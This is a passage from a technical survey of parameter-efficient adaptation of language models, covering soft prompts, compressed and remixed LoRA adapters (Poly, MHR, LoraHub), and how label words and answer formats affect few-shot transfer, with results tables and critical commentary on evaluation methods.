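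The 100 examples helped much more on some tasks than on others. On SNLI, the summed prompt scored 79.2 before any training. On the two topic tasks, which have their own sets of classes, it scored zero before training, and the examples raised it to 83.0 and 61.1. ATTEMPT did much worse than a randomly initialized prompt on both topic tasks. Belanec and colleagues attribute its generally weak results to the small number of source prompts.

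A library of prompts is also tied to the model that produced it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tried moving soft prompts between versions of a vision-language model. The transferred vectors did better than a written description of the same prompt on 18 of 20 object-detection datasets, and the average gain across all 20 was 2.3 points. But the benefit varied between kinds of images, so a developer who changes models may still have to retrain the library.

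### Compressing LoRA adapters

Recent work applies the idea behind intrinsic prompt tuning to LoRA, using a linear decomposition instead of an autoencoder. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) analysed 500 LoRA adapters for different tasks on Mistral-7B and found that 16 or fewer directions in every layer held most of their information. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) extracts such directions from existing adapters, freezes them, and trains only coefficients for a new task. Each of the two LoRA factors needs k × p coefficients, where k is the number of directions and p can be as small as 1. With k = 16 and p = 1, that would be 32 numbers per adapted matrix, or about 2,000 for a 32-layer model with two adapted matrices per layer.

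Directions that describe existing adapters well may still miss what a new task requires, just as Qin and colleagues' encoder failed on unfamiliar prompts. *EigenLoRAx* (2025) partly addresses this when few adapters are available by adding random directions orthogonal to the extracted ones, so training is not limited to directions found in earlier tasks.

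## Can a new task be learned by remixing adapters trained on other tasks?

The shared directions in the last few methods came from separately trained adapters. A developer can instead train a set of adapters together for mixing, then adapt to a new task by choosing the proportions. Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues introduced this design, now known as Polytropon or Poly, in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning* (2022). They assumed that many tasks draw on a small number of reusable skills and that each skill can have its own adapter. A dialogue task, for example, requires both recognising what the user wants and writing text. If these assumptions hold, a new task may need only a new combination of existing adapters.

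### An inventory of adapters

Poly has an inventory of m LoRA adapters for each weight matrix it adapts, where m is far smaller than the number of training tasks. A routing matrix Z, with one row per task and one column per adapter, determines which adapters each task uses. Each layer has its own routing matrix. Poly trains the adapters and routing matrices together on all the training tasks and keeps the language model frozen.

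Ideally each entry would be on or off, so that a task could use any subset of the adapters. Gradient descent cannot train an on/off choice directly, so each entry passes through a noisy sigmoid function that gives a value between 0 and 1. Training pushed nearly all the values close to 0 or 1. Ponti and colleagues also used a higher learning rate for the routing than for the adapters, to discourage every task from using every adapter.

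If ẑ_τ,i is the value for task τ and adapter i, the routing weights are

α_i = ẑ_τ,i / Σ_j ẑ_τ,j

and the task's own adapter has the two factors

A_τ = Σ α_i A_i and B_τ = Σ α_i B_i

Dividing by the sum keeps the mixture at a similar size however many adapters are active. Because the formula mixes the factors separately, the product A_τB_τ also contains cross terms such as α₁α₂A₁B₂, which appear in neither original adapter.

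Ponti and colleagues trained the system on 120 CrossFit tasks with BART-large and adapted it to 20 others, training both the adapters and the routing. It averaged 56.9, against 53.9 for a single adapter shared by all training tasks. About three quarters of that lead came from two of the 20 tasks, news topics and a hate-speech dataset. Assigning one adapter to each of four task types by hand gave 43.0. In a separate experiment with a grid-world game, learned routing also needed fewer training episodes than routing based on the skills the game's designers had built into each level. Learned adapters therefore need not match the skills a person would list.

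### Mixing blocks instead of whole adapters

Poly can only turn a whole adapter up or down. Caccia and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization*, divide each factor into h blocks of rows, called heads, and mix every block separately. With A_j[k] for block k of adapter j, the mixed block is

A_τ[k] = Σ_j A_j[k] · ẑ_τ,j,k / Σ_j ẑ_τ,j,k

Stacking the h mixed blocks gives the full factor A_τ, and B_τ works the same way. This method is multi-head routing, or MHR.

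Suppose there are two adapters whose first factors are A₁ = (1, 2, 3, 4) and A₂ = (5, 6, 7, 8), and two heads, so that each block has two entries. For the first head, the routing values are 0.9 and 0.3, which become weights of 0.75 and 0.25 after division by their sum. The first block is then

0.75 × (1, 2) + 0.25 × (5, 6) = (2, 3)

For the second head, values of 0.2 and 0.6 become weights of 0.25 and 0.75:

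0.25 × (3, 4) + 0.75 × (7, 8) = (6, 7)

The mixed factor is (2, 3, 6, 7). Poly could not produce it from these adapters. It uses one pair of weights for the whole factor, so each entry would always be 1 larger than the one before. MHR needs four routing weights instead of two for this added flexibility.

With m adapters, using h heads instead of one raises the number of routing weights per matrix from m to m × h, which is still tiny compared with the number of parameters in the adapters. Caccia and colleagues found that adding heads improved results more than adding adapters, which also increases the number of shared parameters proportionally.

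### Training only the routing weights

Standard Poly and MHR continue to train the adapters on each new task. Poly-z and MHR-z freeze the adapters and train only new, randomly initialized routing weights. The reported parameter counts are consistent with eight adapters at each of 432 weight matrices, which gives 8 × 432 = 3,456 routing weights for Poly-z. MHR-z uses 64 heads, which brings its total to 221,184.

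The table compares them with ordinary LoRA and with T-Few, a few-shot method that trains (IA)³ scaling vectors. Both baselines start from a single adapter trained on all the training tasks. The first two score columns show average accuracy on the T0 test tasks, first with T0-11B and then with T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model without T0's earlier training on instructions. The last column shows average overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) on 20 Super-Natural Instructions tasks, again with T5-XL.

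| Method | Trained on the new task (T0-11B) | T0-11B | T5-XL | Super-Natural Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly-z | 3,500 routing weights | 70.0 | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| MHR-z | 221,000 routing weights | 72.9 | 68.3 | 68.0 |
| T-Few / (IA)³ | 1.1 million scaling factors | 72.5 | 62.4 | – |
| LoRA | one adapter | 72.3 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Poly | all adapters and routing weights | 74.9 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
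| MHR | all adapters and routing weights | 74.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

On T0-11B, MHR-z roughly matches T-Few with a fifth of the trainable parameters. Its 0.4-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. Poly-z scores 2.5 points lower than T-Few but trains about 300 times fewer parameters. Training the adapters too raises the score 2 points above MHR-z's.

The T0 scores are somewhat optimistic. Caccia and colleagues evaluated each run every 50 epochs and reported the best validation accuracy for each task, so they used the same labels to choose the checkpoint and to measure its accuracy. This applies to every method in the first two columns, but it may favour those whose scores fluctuate most. The Super-Natural Instructions results come from separate test examples, but they are less clearly few-shot because each task had 100 training examples and 100 more for validation.

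The number of routing weights to train does not grow with the width of the model. Poly-z and MHR-z train the same number of weights on T5-XL as on T0-11B, whereas (IA)³ trains fewer on the smaller T5-XL (540,000). On Super-Natural Instructions, where adapters cover fewer matrices, the budgets fall to about 2,100 weights for Poly-z and 147,000 for MHR-z.

Sharing routing weights across several layers also makes MHR-z smaller. With about 3,000 weights, it still outperformed Poly-z on T5-XL. At that size, mixing small blocks the same way across many layers worked better than mixing whole adapters differently in each layer.

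The shared inventory is much larger than any of these budgets. On T5-XL, it has 17 million parameters, which a developer has to train on the T0 training tasks and store. Poly and MHR train all 17 million again for each new task, although the result can be merged into a single adapter of 2.2 million parameters. MHR-z stores one copy of the inventory and only the routing weights for each task.

### Averaging works as well as routing

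Ponti and colleagues attributed Poly's results to recombination, in which the model learns a new task by selecting the relevant adapters and adjusting them. Caccia and colleagues tested this by discarding the routing after training on the earlier tasks. Their variant, MHR-μ, averages all the adapters with equal weights and fine-tunes the resulting single adapter on the new task.

Selecting the right adapters seems to matter little, because MHR-μ, which averages them instead, did as well as MHR. On T5-XL, both scored 69.1, and averaging slightly lowered Poly's score, from 68.0 to 67.8. On Super-Natural Instructions, both MHR versions scored 68.5, and averaging slightly raised Poly's score, from 67.8 to 68.3.

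The gains depend partly on learned routing during multitask training, not on averaging alone. When Caccia and colleagues assigned adapters at random during this training and averaged them afterwards, the score was 66.0, the same as ordinary LoRA. AdapterSoup, which trains one adapter per task and averages those from the most similar tasks, scored 62.1. The gradients of different training tasks pointed in more similar directions under MHR than under Poly or a single shared adapter, which suggests that the tasks interfered less. Caccia and colleagues conclude that routing helps mainly by improving multitask training, which leaves a better starting point for fine-tuning.

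This explanation covers only part of the success of MHR-z. After averaging, MHR-μ still trains 2.2 million parameters on T5-XL, which can adapt to the new task. In MHR-z, only the routing weights can adapt. Before fine-tuning, the plain average of the adapters performs poorly. It scored 48.0 on the T0 test tasks, compared with 43.2 for T5-XL with no adapter and 56.5 for a LoRA adapter trained on the same earlier tasks. Choosing the routing weights with a few labelled examples brought MHR-z to 68.3. Checkpoint selection helped that score but is unlikely to account for a 20-point difference, so the proportions in which the adapters are mixed matter when the adapters are frozen.

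Even so, the routing weights may not select skills. On T5-XL, MHR-z trains one routing weight for every ten parameters in a single LoRA adapter. With so many weights, it may work much like the subspace methods described earlier, with the inventory supplying good directions in which to change the model. Better multitask training would then help by improving those directions. Poly-z, which can only mix whole adapters, is closer to the original idea of combining skills, and it does worse than LoRA on T0-11B and Super-Natural Instructions. Training only routing weights over the adapters from the random-assignment experiment would help decide between the two explanations.

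*Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of directions matters. It freezes both LoRA factors and trains only a 16 × 16 matrix between them, or 256 numbers per adapted matrix. With frozen directions from earlier LoRA training, the method scored 54.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, compared with 56.2% for a fully trainable LoRA. So a small trained part can do nearly as well as a large one if the frozen directions suit the task, but directions taken from other tasks may not suit it.

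### Searching for twenty coefficients

Poly and MHR require joint training of the whole inventory. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, work with adapters that were trained independently, one per task. For a new task, they draw 20 adapters at random from a pool covering nearly 200 tasks and combine them as

(w₁A₁ + … + w₂₀A₂₀)(w₁B₁ + … + w₂₀B₂₀)

The same 20 coefficients apply throughout the model, and they can be negative. A gradient-free search, usually the CMA-ES method used in black-box tuning, looks for the coefficients that minimise

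L + α Σ |w_i|

where L is the loss on five labelled examples and the second term discourages extreme values. The search takes less than a minute on one GPU and about 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 34 for LoRA training.

Huang and colleagues tested this on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, using FLAN-T5-large, a model already trained to follow instructions. They scored every trained baseline at the end of training, without selecting a checkpoint. The scores below are percentages of exactly correct answers, averaged over three draws of the five examples.

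| Method | All 27 tasks | Disambiguation | Dyck Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| LoraHub, 20 coefficients | 34.7 | 45.2 | 1.0 |
| (IA)³ | 31.6 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| LoRA | 37.7 | 68.0 | 22.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.1 | 68.2 | 19.5 |
| In-context learning | 37.3 | 69.1 | 0.9 |

Tuning twenty coefficients gained 7.7 points over no adaptation, which is good for such a small budget, but LoRA and full fine-tuning did better with the same five examples. Using only the adapter with the lowest loss on the examples scored lower, at 31.7, so mixing helped. Huang and colleagues also report an average of 41.2, but that figure uses the best of the three runs for each task.

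About 70% of LoraHub's gain came from three tasks: disambiguation, three-object logical deduction, and hyperbaton, which tests adjective order. These tasks use multiple-choice questions with two or three options, yet the unadapted model scored between 0 and 7%, far below chance, probably because exact matching rejected the form of its answers. The coefficients may therefore have helped largely by making the model answer in the expected form.

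LoraHub failed on Dyck Languages, where the model has to close a sequence of brackets correctly. It scored 1.0, no better than the unadapted model, while LoRA reached 22.2 from the same five examples. The examples were therefore enough to make some progress on the task, but LoraHub's search found no useful mixture of the existing adapters. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to large differences between the new task and those in the pool.

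### Tasks as combinations of codes

Shao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Task Representations for Large Language Models*, replace continuous weights with discrete choices. They use multitask training to learn a codebook, a fixed set of codes, and represent each task as a combination of them. They represent a new task as a new combination of the same codes, with no written prompt. Some of the codes had meanings that people could recognise, and changing the codes gave some control over the model.

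This method outperformed prompt-based methods on average in zero-label learning, where the new task has no labelled examples. MHR-z and LoraHub were tested in few-shot settings, so their scores can't be compared directly with this method's to decide which representation is better. In theory, discrete codes suit small datasets, because a choice from a short list can be described in few bits, which tightens the generalisation bound discussed earlier. But if the existing codes don't fit a new task, the method can't use values between them.

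### Adapters from public collections

More recently, *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) used MHR to model individual people, treating each as a task and their routing weights as a "style vector". *LiST* (2026) chooses a separate mixture for every input. It finds adapters from related tasks and searches over their weights in the mixture without using labels. If the search brings no improvement by LiST's own measure, it uses a default mixture for the task.

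In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of mixing independently trained adapters. They collected 958 user-published LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tested ways to combine them on 62 tasks. Each task had 100 labelled examples, normally 80 for training and 20 for validation. They also trained an ordinary LoRA adapter from scratch on each task's 100 examples, a comparison that earlier work had often left out.

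| Method | Average accuracy, public adapters only | With the new adapter in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.7 | – |
| Plain average of 30 adapters | 49.6 | 53.6 |
| LoraHub, one coefficient per adapter | 56.3 | 66.3 |
| AdaMerging, separate coefficients for each matrix | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, separate coefficients for each matrix | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| New LoRA adapter alone | – | 65.7 |

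Liu and colleagues read this as a disappointing result for recycled adapters, since mixing them did not beat training a new one. The result is more encouraging for someone who wants a small per-task budget. With 30 adapters, 32 layers and seven matrices per layer, the finer methods train 30 × 32 × 7 = 6,720 coefficients, yet they score only half a point below the new rank-64 LoRA adapter, which has about 168 million parameters. LoraHub, with 30 coefficients, scored much lower, but unlike the finer methods it also uses a gradient-free search.

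It is uncertain how much the published adapters contributed. When the mixture included the new adapter, Liu and colleagues replaced the weights of all the others with random numbers, and it still scored 67.2%, compared with 67.5% with the real weights. They suggest that mixing acts mainly as regularisation, which limits overfitting, although dropout, weight decay and smaller batches did not produce the same gain. This control does not show how adapters with random weights would do without the new one. When the new adapter was left out, the published adapters that scored best on the training examples clearly beat ones chosen at random.

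Mixing worked better when Liu and colleagues used adapters they had trained themselves on the other 61 tasks. As they removed the best-matching adapters, the benefit gradually shrank to about that of random adapters. Real transfer therefore depended on having adapters for closely related tasks in the pool, and even the 958 public adapters seldom included them.

Combining relevant adapters can still fail if the new task requires using one adapter's output as another's input. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live. They combined the two by averaging them or by using a fixed rule to select between them, without training on the new task. Accuracy on questions about where a person's spouse lives stayed below 10% in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

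Their mathematical analysis of a simplified one-layer transformer shows why. Each adapter responds to the pattern of its kind of question and raises the score of its own answer. The combined question partly matches both patterns, so adding the adapters blends the two answers, when the model should use the result of the first fact to look up the second. Changing the mixing weights changes the proportions of the blend but does not add the missing lookup.

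Combining the adapters worked when both had also been trained on worked examples of two-step reasoning about other, invented people. These examples raised accuracy from 7.8% to 94.1% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy was 3.9% when the training included the same invented facts without the written-out reasoning. Worked examples about other relationships, such as where someone studied, still raised it to 92.2%. The adapters' training had to include the way of combining the facts, but the particular facts did not need to appear together.

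## What happens when the answer format or the label words change?

Some of the failures described so far came from the form of the answer. LoraHub gained most on multiple-choice tasks where the unadapted model had scored below chance, probably because it answered in the wrong form. Yang and colleagues' vector for SNLI failed on almost every task that used other label words. Such failures can occur when the developer picks new words for classes that the model already tells apart, when the new task has classes that none of the earlier training tasks had, or when the new task needs another answer format, such as a letter instead of a class name.

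When a model fills a gap, it computes a hidden vector h there and scores each word by the dot product of h with a vector w for that word. In prompt tuning the word vectors stay fixed, so with the label words "good" and "bad" the model answers "good" if

(w_good − w_bad) · h > 0

A pretrained model usually meets this condition for positive reviews, because "good" is a likely word after them. If the developer instead uses "dog" for positive and "cat" for negative, the hidden vectors of positive and negative reviews must differ along w_dog − w_cat, and nothing in pretraining would have made them differ that way. The soft prompt has to create this difference by changing what the frozen layers compute. If the developer swaps "good" and "bad", the useful direction already exists but has the wrong sign. Full fine-tuning has more freedom in both cases, since it can change the word vectors and every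 layer before them.

New classes cause trouble mainly for methods that rely on shared parameters. A plain pretrained model may easily separate news topics when prompted with natural label words such as "sport" and "politics". But if a decoder or a set of adapters was trained only on sentiment and entailment, it was never trained to identify a text's topic, and there may be no setting of its few free parameters that does so.

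Changing the answer format changes what the model has to do to answer. In a multiple-choice question, the letter B stands for whatever option follows it, so the model has to read the options, match one to the text and output its letter. For a free-text answer, it has to generate a series of words and then stop. The trained vector has to trigger the behaviour the format requires in the frozen model, as well as make it select the correct class.

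### New words for the same two classes

Gu and colleagues tested four pairs of label words on SST-2. They trained a soft prompt for a frozen T5-XXL on 32 examples, using the added text "It was ___". Accuracy was 87.6% with good/bad and 60.0% with dog/cat. They ran full fine-tuning only with good/bad, so their experiment cannot show whether odd label words are hard for every method or especially hard for a frozen model.

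An earlier experiment in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) provides most of the missing control. It trained all the weights of RoBERTa-large on 32 SST-2 examples with the same added text. The table gives accuracy, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets. The first word in each pair stands for positive.

| Label words | Frozen T5-XXL, soft prompt trained | RoBERTa-large, all weights trained |
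|---|---|---|
| good / bad | 87.6 (6.6) | 92.5 (1.0) |
| great / terrible | 86.9 (7.9) | 92.7 (0.9) |
| cat / dog | – | 91.5 (1.4) |
| dog / cat | 60.0 (7.6) | 86.2 (5.4) |
| bad / good | 76.3 (11.7) | – |
| terrible / great | – | 83.2 (6.9) |

With dog/cat as the label words instead of good/bad, the frozen model scored 28 points lower and the fully trained model 6 points lower. Swapping good and bad lowered their scores by similar amounts, 11 and 10 points respectively. Freezing the model thus seems to make unrelated words much more harmful, but swapped words hardly more so. The two models also differ about thirtyfold in size and in their pretraining, so running both methods on one model would give better evidence. The 28-point drop is far too large to be noise, but the 11-point drop is only about twice its standard error.

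The frozen model does better with misleading (swapped) label words than with meaningless ones such as dog/cat. Based on the formula above, this may be because swapped words need only a change of sign along a direction that the model already uses. Training also starts from a lower accuracy with swapped words. Sun and colleagues' untrained RoBERTa-large scored 79.8% on SST-2 with sensible label words, and swapping the two words would reduce that to 20.2%. If T5-XXL starts from a similar level, the soft prompt raised its accuracy by more than 50 points with swapped words and only about 10 with dog/cat.

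On harder tasks, a model can remain sensitive to the choice of label words even when all its weights are trained. On SNLI, with 16 examples for each of three classes, Gao and colleagues assigned "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" to the wrong classes, and accuracy fell from 77.2% to 60.6%. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran a larger test on RTE, an entailment dataset where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. They trained all 235 million parameters of ALBERT on between 4 and 256 examples. At 32 examples, median accuracy was 22 points higher with "yes" for entailment and "no" for the rest than with the two words swapped. With arbitrary pairs such as cat/dog, median accuracy was often below 60% even after 64 examples.

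Even label words with a suitable meaning were not equally good. Pairs such as "agree" and "disagree" took much longer to learn than "yes" and "no", and the gap closed only at 256 examples. The label words mattered more than the wording of the question. In a 3-billion-parameter T0 model, the irrelevant question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with yes/no answers often gave much better results than a sensible question with cat/dog answers. People would find the sensible question easier because they would only have to remember which animal stands for which class.

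The same ranking of label words on SST-2 appears with other small models. *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) reports better results for good/bad and great/terrible than for dog/cat or swapped words with both RoBERTa-base and ELECTRA-base, which was pretrained to spot replaced words.

A developer can search for label words automatically, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words contains 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and many of them will fit 32 examples by chance. Gao and colleagues therefore list, for each class, the words to which the model assigns the highest probability in that class's examples before fine-tuning. They keep the combinations with the best accuracy at that stage, train a model with each, and choose one using a validation set as small as the training set. This adds no trained parameters, but it multiplies the number of training runs.

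### From classification to other tasks, and back

Qin and colleagues tested transfer more harshly with intrinsic prompt tuning, where a frozen decoder expands a few trained numbers into a full soft prompt. They trained one decoder on 35 classification tasks and another on 35 tasks of other kinds, such as question answering, summarisation and dialogue. The table shows average scores on tasks the decoder was not trained on.

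| Decoder trained on | Tested on | 5 numbers | 100 numbers | 250 numbers | Ordinary prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 8 classification tasks | 21.0 | 38.1 | 35.0 | 50.9 |
| Classification | 77 other tasks | 0.7 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 25.7 |
| Other tasks | 42 other tasks | 17.4 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 28.0 |
| Other tasks | 43 classification tasks | 1.0 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 49.0 |

With 250 trained numbers, both decoders reached less than a third of prompt tuning's score on the unfamiliar kind of task, compared with 69% and 86% on the familiar kind. Smaller vectors failed almost completely. An average of 1.0 on 43 classification tasks is much worse than guessing among the permitted answers, so the model must usually have gotten the answer format wrong, writing something that was not a class name.

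An ordinary soft prompt reached 49.0 on these tasks with the same few examples, so the frozen model could do them. Restricting the prompts to those the decoder can produce caused the failure. It is harder to tell which feature of the new tasks was responsible, because moving from summarisation to classification changes the skill, the classes and the format together.

A narrower experiment removed one type of task at a time from the decoder's training. Performance on the removed type dropped sharply for topic classification, fact checking and entailment, but only a little for dialogue, reading comprehension and tests of grammar. Qin and colleagues attribute this difference to the skills each type requires. However, topic tasks also have class names that few other tasks use, so new classes and new label words could explain their drop equally well.

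Ordinary prompt tuning can recover from such a mismatch with enough examples. Belanec and colleagues' summed prompts did so after starting from a score of zero on two topic tasks. Their training could change every number in the prompt, whereas Qin and colleagues' search was limited to prompts that the decoder could produce.

### Does a starting prompt have to share the format?

If full-size prompts can recover from the wrong format, a prompt from a task with another format might still be a good starting point. In *Few-shot Unified Question Answering*, Bansal, Yavuz and colleagues (2023) compared a format-specific search for starting prompts, limited to source tasks with the same answer format, with a format-agnostic search of all source tasks. They used T5-base, prompts of 100 vectors, and 16 new question-answering datasets whose formats included multiple choice, yes or no, copying a phrase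 from a passage, and free text. For each dataset, they trained a prompt on the few examples, found the three source-task prompts most similar to it, averaged those three, and trained the average on the new task.

With 32 examples, the format-specific prompts averaged 45.8, the format-agnostic prompts 46.9, and prompts that started from random words 42.8. With 64 examples, the format-specific prompts averaged 49.3 and the format-agnostic prompts 48.9. Starting from a source prompt clearly helped, but restricting the search to one format made no consistent difference.

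| New datasets | Format-specific prompt | Format-agnostic prompt | Full fine-tuning on many tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 similar to the source tasks | 43.3 | 44.1 | 48.3 |
| 5 from a new subject area | 45.6 | 45.1 | 44.1 |
| 5 that need a new kind of reasoning | 48.9 | 52.0 | 48.3 |

The format-agnostic search had its largest lead, 3 points, on datasets that needed a new kind of reasoning, where it could pick source tasks that resembled the new one in content. For DREAM, a set of multiple-choice questions about dialogues, it included the prompt for QuAC, where the model answers questions in a conversation by copying phrases from a text. Similar content can evidently make up for a different format. The lead shrank to 2 points with 64 examples, and each score is an average of only three runs, so the lead could partly be due to chance.

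These results are compatible with the decoder's near-zero scores. Bansal and colleagues used only question-answering tasks, whose formats differ less than those of summarisation and sentiment classification. They also kept the whole prompt trainable, so a source prompt in the wrong format adds some training steps but does not rule out any solution.

### Three remedies

The developer can avoid unfamiliar label words by training a new vector for each class, or avoid unfamiliar formats by recasting every task as multiple choice or entailment. The table compares what each remedy requires for a task with 14 classes.

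| Remedy | Added to the per-task budget | Prepared beforehand | Cost of one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned label vectors | 14 vectors, or 14,336 numbers in RoBERTa-large | nothing | one pass through the model |
| Multiple choice | nothing | a soft prompt trained on artificial multiple-choice questions | one pass, with all 14 options in the input |
| Entailment | an output layer, the same for any number of classes | a copy of the model trained on entailment | 14 passes, one per class |

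### Learning the label vectors

Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), in *WARP*, replace the fixed word vectors w with trainable ones. For K prompt vectors, C classes and embedding width E, the per-task budget is

E × (K + C)

In RoBERTa-large, where E is 1,024, a two-class task with eight prompt vectors requires 10,240 trained numbers, including 2,048 for the label vectors. The label vectors add little to a soft prompt, but they can be large compared with the smallest budgets. Two label vectors for BART-base would raise Qin and colleagues' 250 trained numbers to 1,786.

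Label vectors can only use differences that the hidden vector h already contains. With full training sets, Hambardzumyan and colleagues trained label vectors without a prompt and reached 89.8% accuracy on SST-2, within 7 points of full fine-tuning. On MNLI, the same method reached 70.9%, compared with 90.2% for full fine-tuning, and adding a single prompt vector raised it to 83.9%. The frozen model evidently represents a review's sentiment at the gap without much help, but needs a prompt to represent the relation between two sentences there.

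Some of the learned vectors ended up near real words. On SST-2, the vector for negative was closest to "defective" and the one for positive was closest to "important", which is not a clear opposite. Other vectors were closest to strings with no apparent connection to the class, such as "470". A developer could not have guessed these words and strings, and they do not explain what the model has learned.

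The few-shot version uses ALBERT, whose word vectors have only 128 entries, so each task requires training 1,024 numbers. With 32 examples, it scored 82.4% on CB and 69.1% on RTE. PET, a method that trains all the weights with hand-written templates, scored 87.2% and 67.2%. These are good results for so few numbers, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues used no extra validation data, choosing the learning rate by repeatedly splitting the 32 examples in half. But each score comes from a majority vote of 20 trained models, which brings the total to 20,480 numbers. The label vectors also started as copies of the vectors for words such as "yes", "no" and "maybe", so the developer still had to choose suitable words.

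*PERFECT* (Karimi Mahabadi, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2022) uses neither label words nor a written template. It gives a frozen RoBERTa-large the text and one or more mask tokens, and replaces the label words with trainable vectors that start as random numbers close to zero. These label vectors, the adapters and the normalisation layers are trained on 16 examples per class and total 3.28 million parameters. The label vectors are used only during training, to shape the hidden vectors at the mask tokens. To classify a new text, the method compares the hidden vector at each mask token with its average over each class's training examples and picks the class with the nearest average.

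This method averaged 75.6 on twelve datasets, while a version with hand-picked label words, the same kind of adapters and no template averaged 75.4. On the six single-sentence datasets, starting the label vectors from real words lowered the average from 81.6 to 81.1. The meaning of the label words therefore hardly matters with a budget of this size, because the adapters can make the hidden vectors differ along almost any direction that training requires.

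Smaller budgets gave mixed results. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues replaced the adapters with a soft prompt (about 20,000 trained parameters, including the label vectors), the average on the single-sentence datasets fell to 67.1. Prompt tuning still performed poorly with learned label vectors; its SST-2 accuracy was 70.6%, almost the same as the 70.5% that Gu and colleagues' plain prompt reached with good/bad on a much larger model. Training the model's biases together with label vectors, about 320,000 parameters, gave an average of 81.2, almost as good as the adapters.

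### Recasting tasks as multiple choice

Gu and colleagues convert every classification task into a question with lettered options, so one pre-trained prompt can serve all the tasks. For sentiment, the options are the class names, and for entailment they are "no", "maybe" and "yes". Because real tasks differ in their number of options, Gu and colleagues vary the number from 2 to 16 when pre-training the prompt.

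Their hardest tests were TNews, which has 14 classes of Chinese text, and Yahoo Answers, which has 10 topics. Each had eight training examples per class, for totals of 112 and 80, respectively.

| Method | TNews | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, label words | 43.2 (0.6) | 64.1 (1.9) |
| Prompt tuning, label words | 41.2 (6.2) | 62.0 (4.2) |
| Prompt tuning, multiple choice | 11.8 (2.1) | 60.8 (3.9) |
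| Pre-trained prompt, multiple choice | 50.6 (0.7) | 70.5 (1.9) |

On TNews, converting the task to lettered options without pre-training the soft prompt cut accuracy from 41.2% to 11.8%, where guessing gives 7%. The 112 examples were not enough to train a prompt that made the frozen model both recognise topics and use lettered options. A prompt already pre-trained on lettered options reached 50.6%, 7 points above full fine-tuning. This 39-point gain is strong evidence that the pre-training helped, because the format, model and examples were the same.

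On Yahoo Answers, the same conversion lowered the score by only 1.2 points. That experiment used T5-XXL, while the TNews one used the Chinese model CPM-2, so the difference could come from the model, the language or the number of options. How much an unfamiliar format hurts evidently depends on how well the frozen model can already handle it. The results also don't show whether multiple choice is better than label words for a pre-trained prompt, since Gu and colleagues had no suitable way to pre-train a prompt for topic names.

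The common format also lowered accuracy on some familiar tasks, from 50.2% to 46.0% on SST-5 and from 53.0% to 49.9% on RACE-h, compared with a prompt pre-trained for the task's own form. It raised accuracy from 66.4% to 76.0% on BoolQ and from 58.9% to 65.8% on RTE. These gains came on sentence-pair tasks, which the original artificial task matched poorly. For SST-5, the common format replaced a specialised prompt that had already been trained to rate sentiment.

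### Recasting tasks as entailment

Kim and Yang use an entailment format from Wang and colleagues, in which the model predicts whether the text implies a statement such as "It was great". For more than two classes, the developer pairs the text with one statement per class and picks the class with the highest entailment score. The output always has the same meaning, and the input describes each class, so adding a class requires only a new sentence.

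This remedy depends on the shared parameters, here a full copy of RoBERTa-large, because the method did no better than chance without the earlier entailment training. Kim and Yang put the per-task budget at 3% of the model, or roughly 11 million parameters, which is not tiny either. The five additional prompt vectors hold only 5,120 parameters. Accuracy on SST-2 was already 90.5% without those vectors, and adding them raised it to 91.1%.

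The entailment format suits some classes better than others. With 16 examples per class, the frozen version scored within 3 points of the version with all weights trained on each of four sentiment or opinion datasets. On Subj, where the classes are subjective and objective sentences, it scored 81.5%, compared with 89.5% with all weights trained and 90.8% for full fine-tuning without entailment. On CoLA, which tests grammatical acceptability, it scored 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for always giving the more common answer. Whether a sentence is grammatical has little to do with what it implies, so earlier training on entailment doesn't help there.

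Kim and Yang also tried to turn each example into two by pairing it with two statements. A positive review, for instance, should imply "It was great" but not "It was terrible". Accuracy fell to between 48% and 52% on three sentiment datasets, no better than guessing. This is surprising because a model trained on entailment should be able to judge both statements. Kim and Yang suggest that training with a single statement teaches the model to link the entailment output to the positive class, and that when the second statement breaks this link, the model fails to learn the more general rule from so few examples.

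### Instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks with written instructions, which should reduce both problems by exposing the model to many label words and formats before it sees a new task. T0, an early instruction-tuned model, was trained on more than 60 datasets with hundreds of templates. Webson and Pavlick still found the same order of label words in T0 as in ALBERT. T0 learned fastest with "yes" and "no", more slowly with words of similar meaning, and much more slowly with arbitrary or swapped words.

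More recent tests are only indirect evidence about small trained vectors, because they either prompt a model without training it or fine-tune it. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models and their base versions on multiple-choice questions, changing only how the options were labelled. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between the best and worst labelling in only five, so it did not reliably make the models less sensitive to the labelling.

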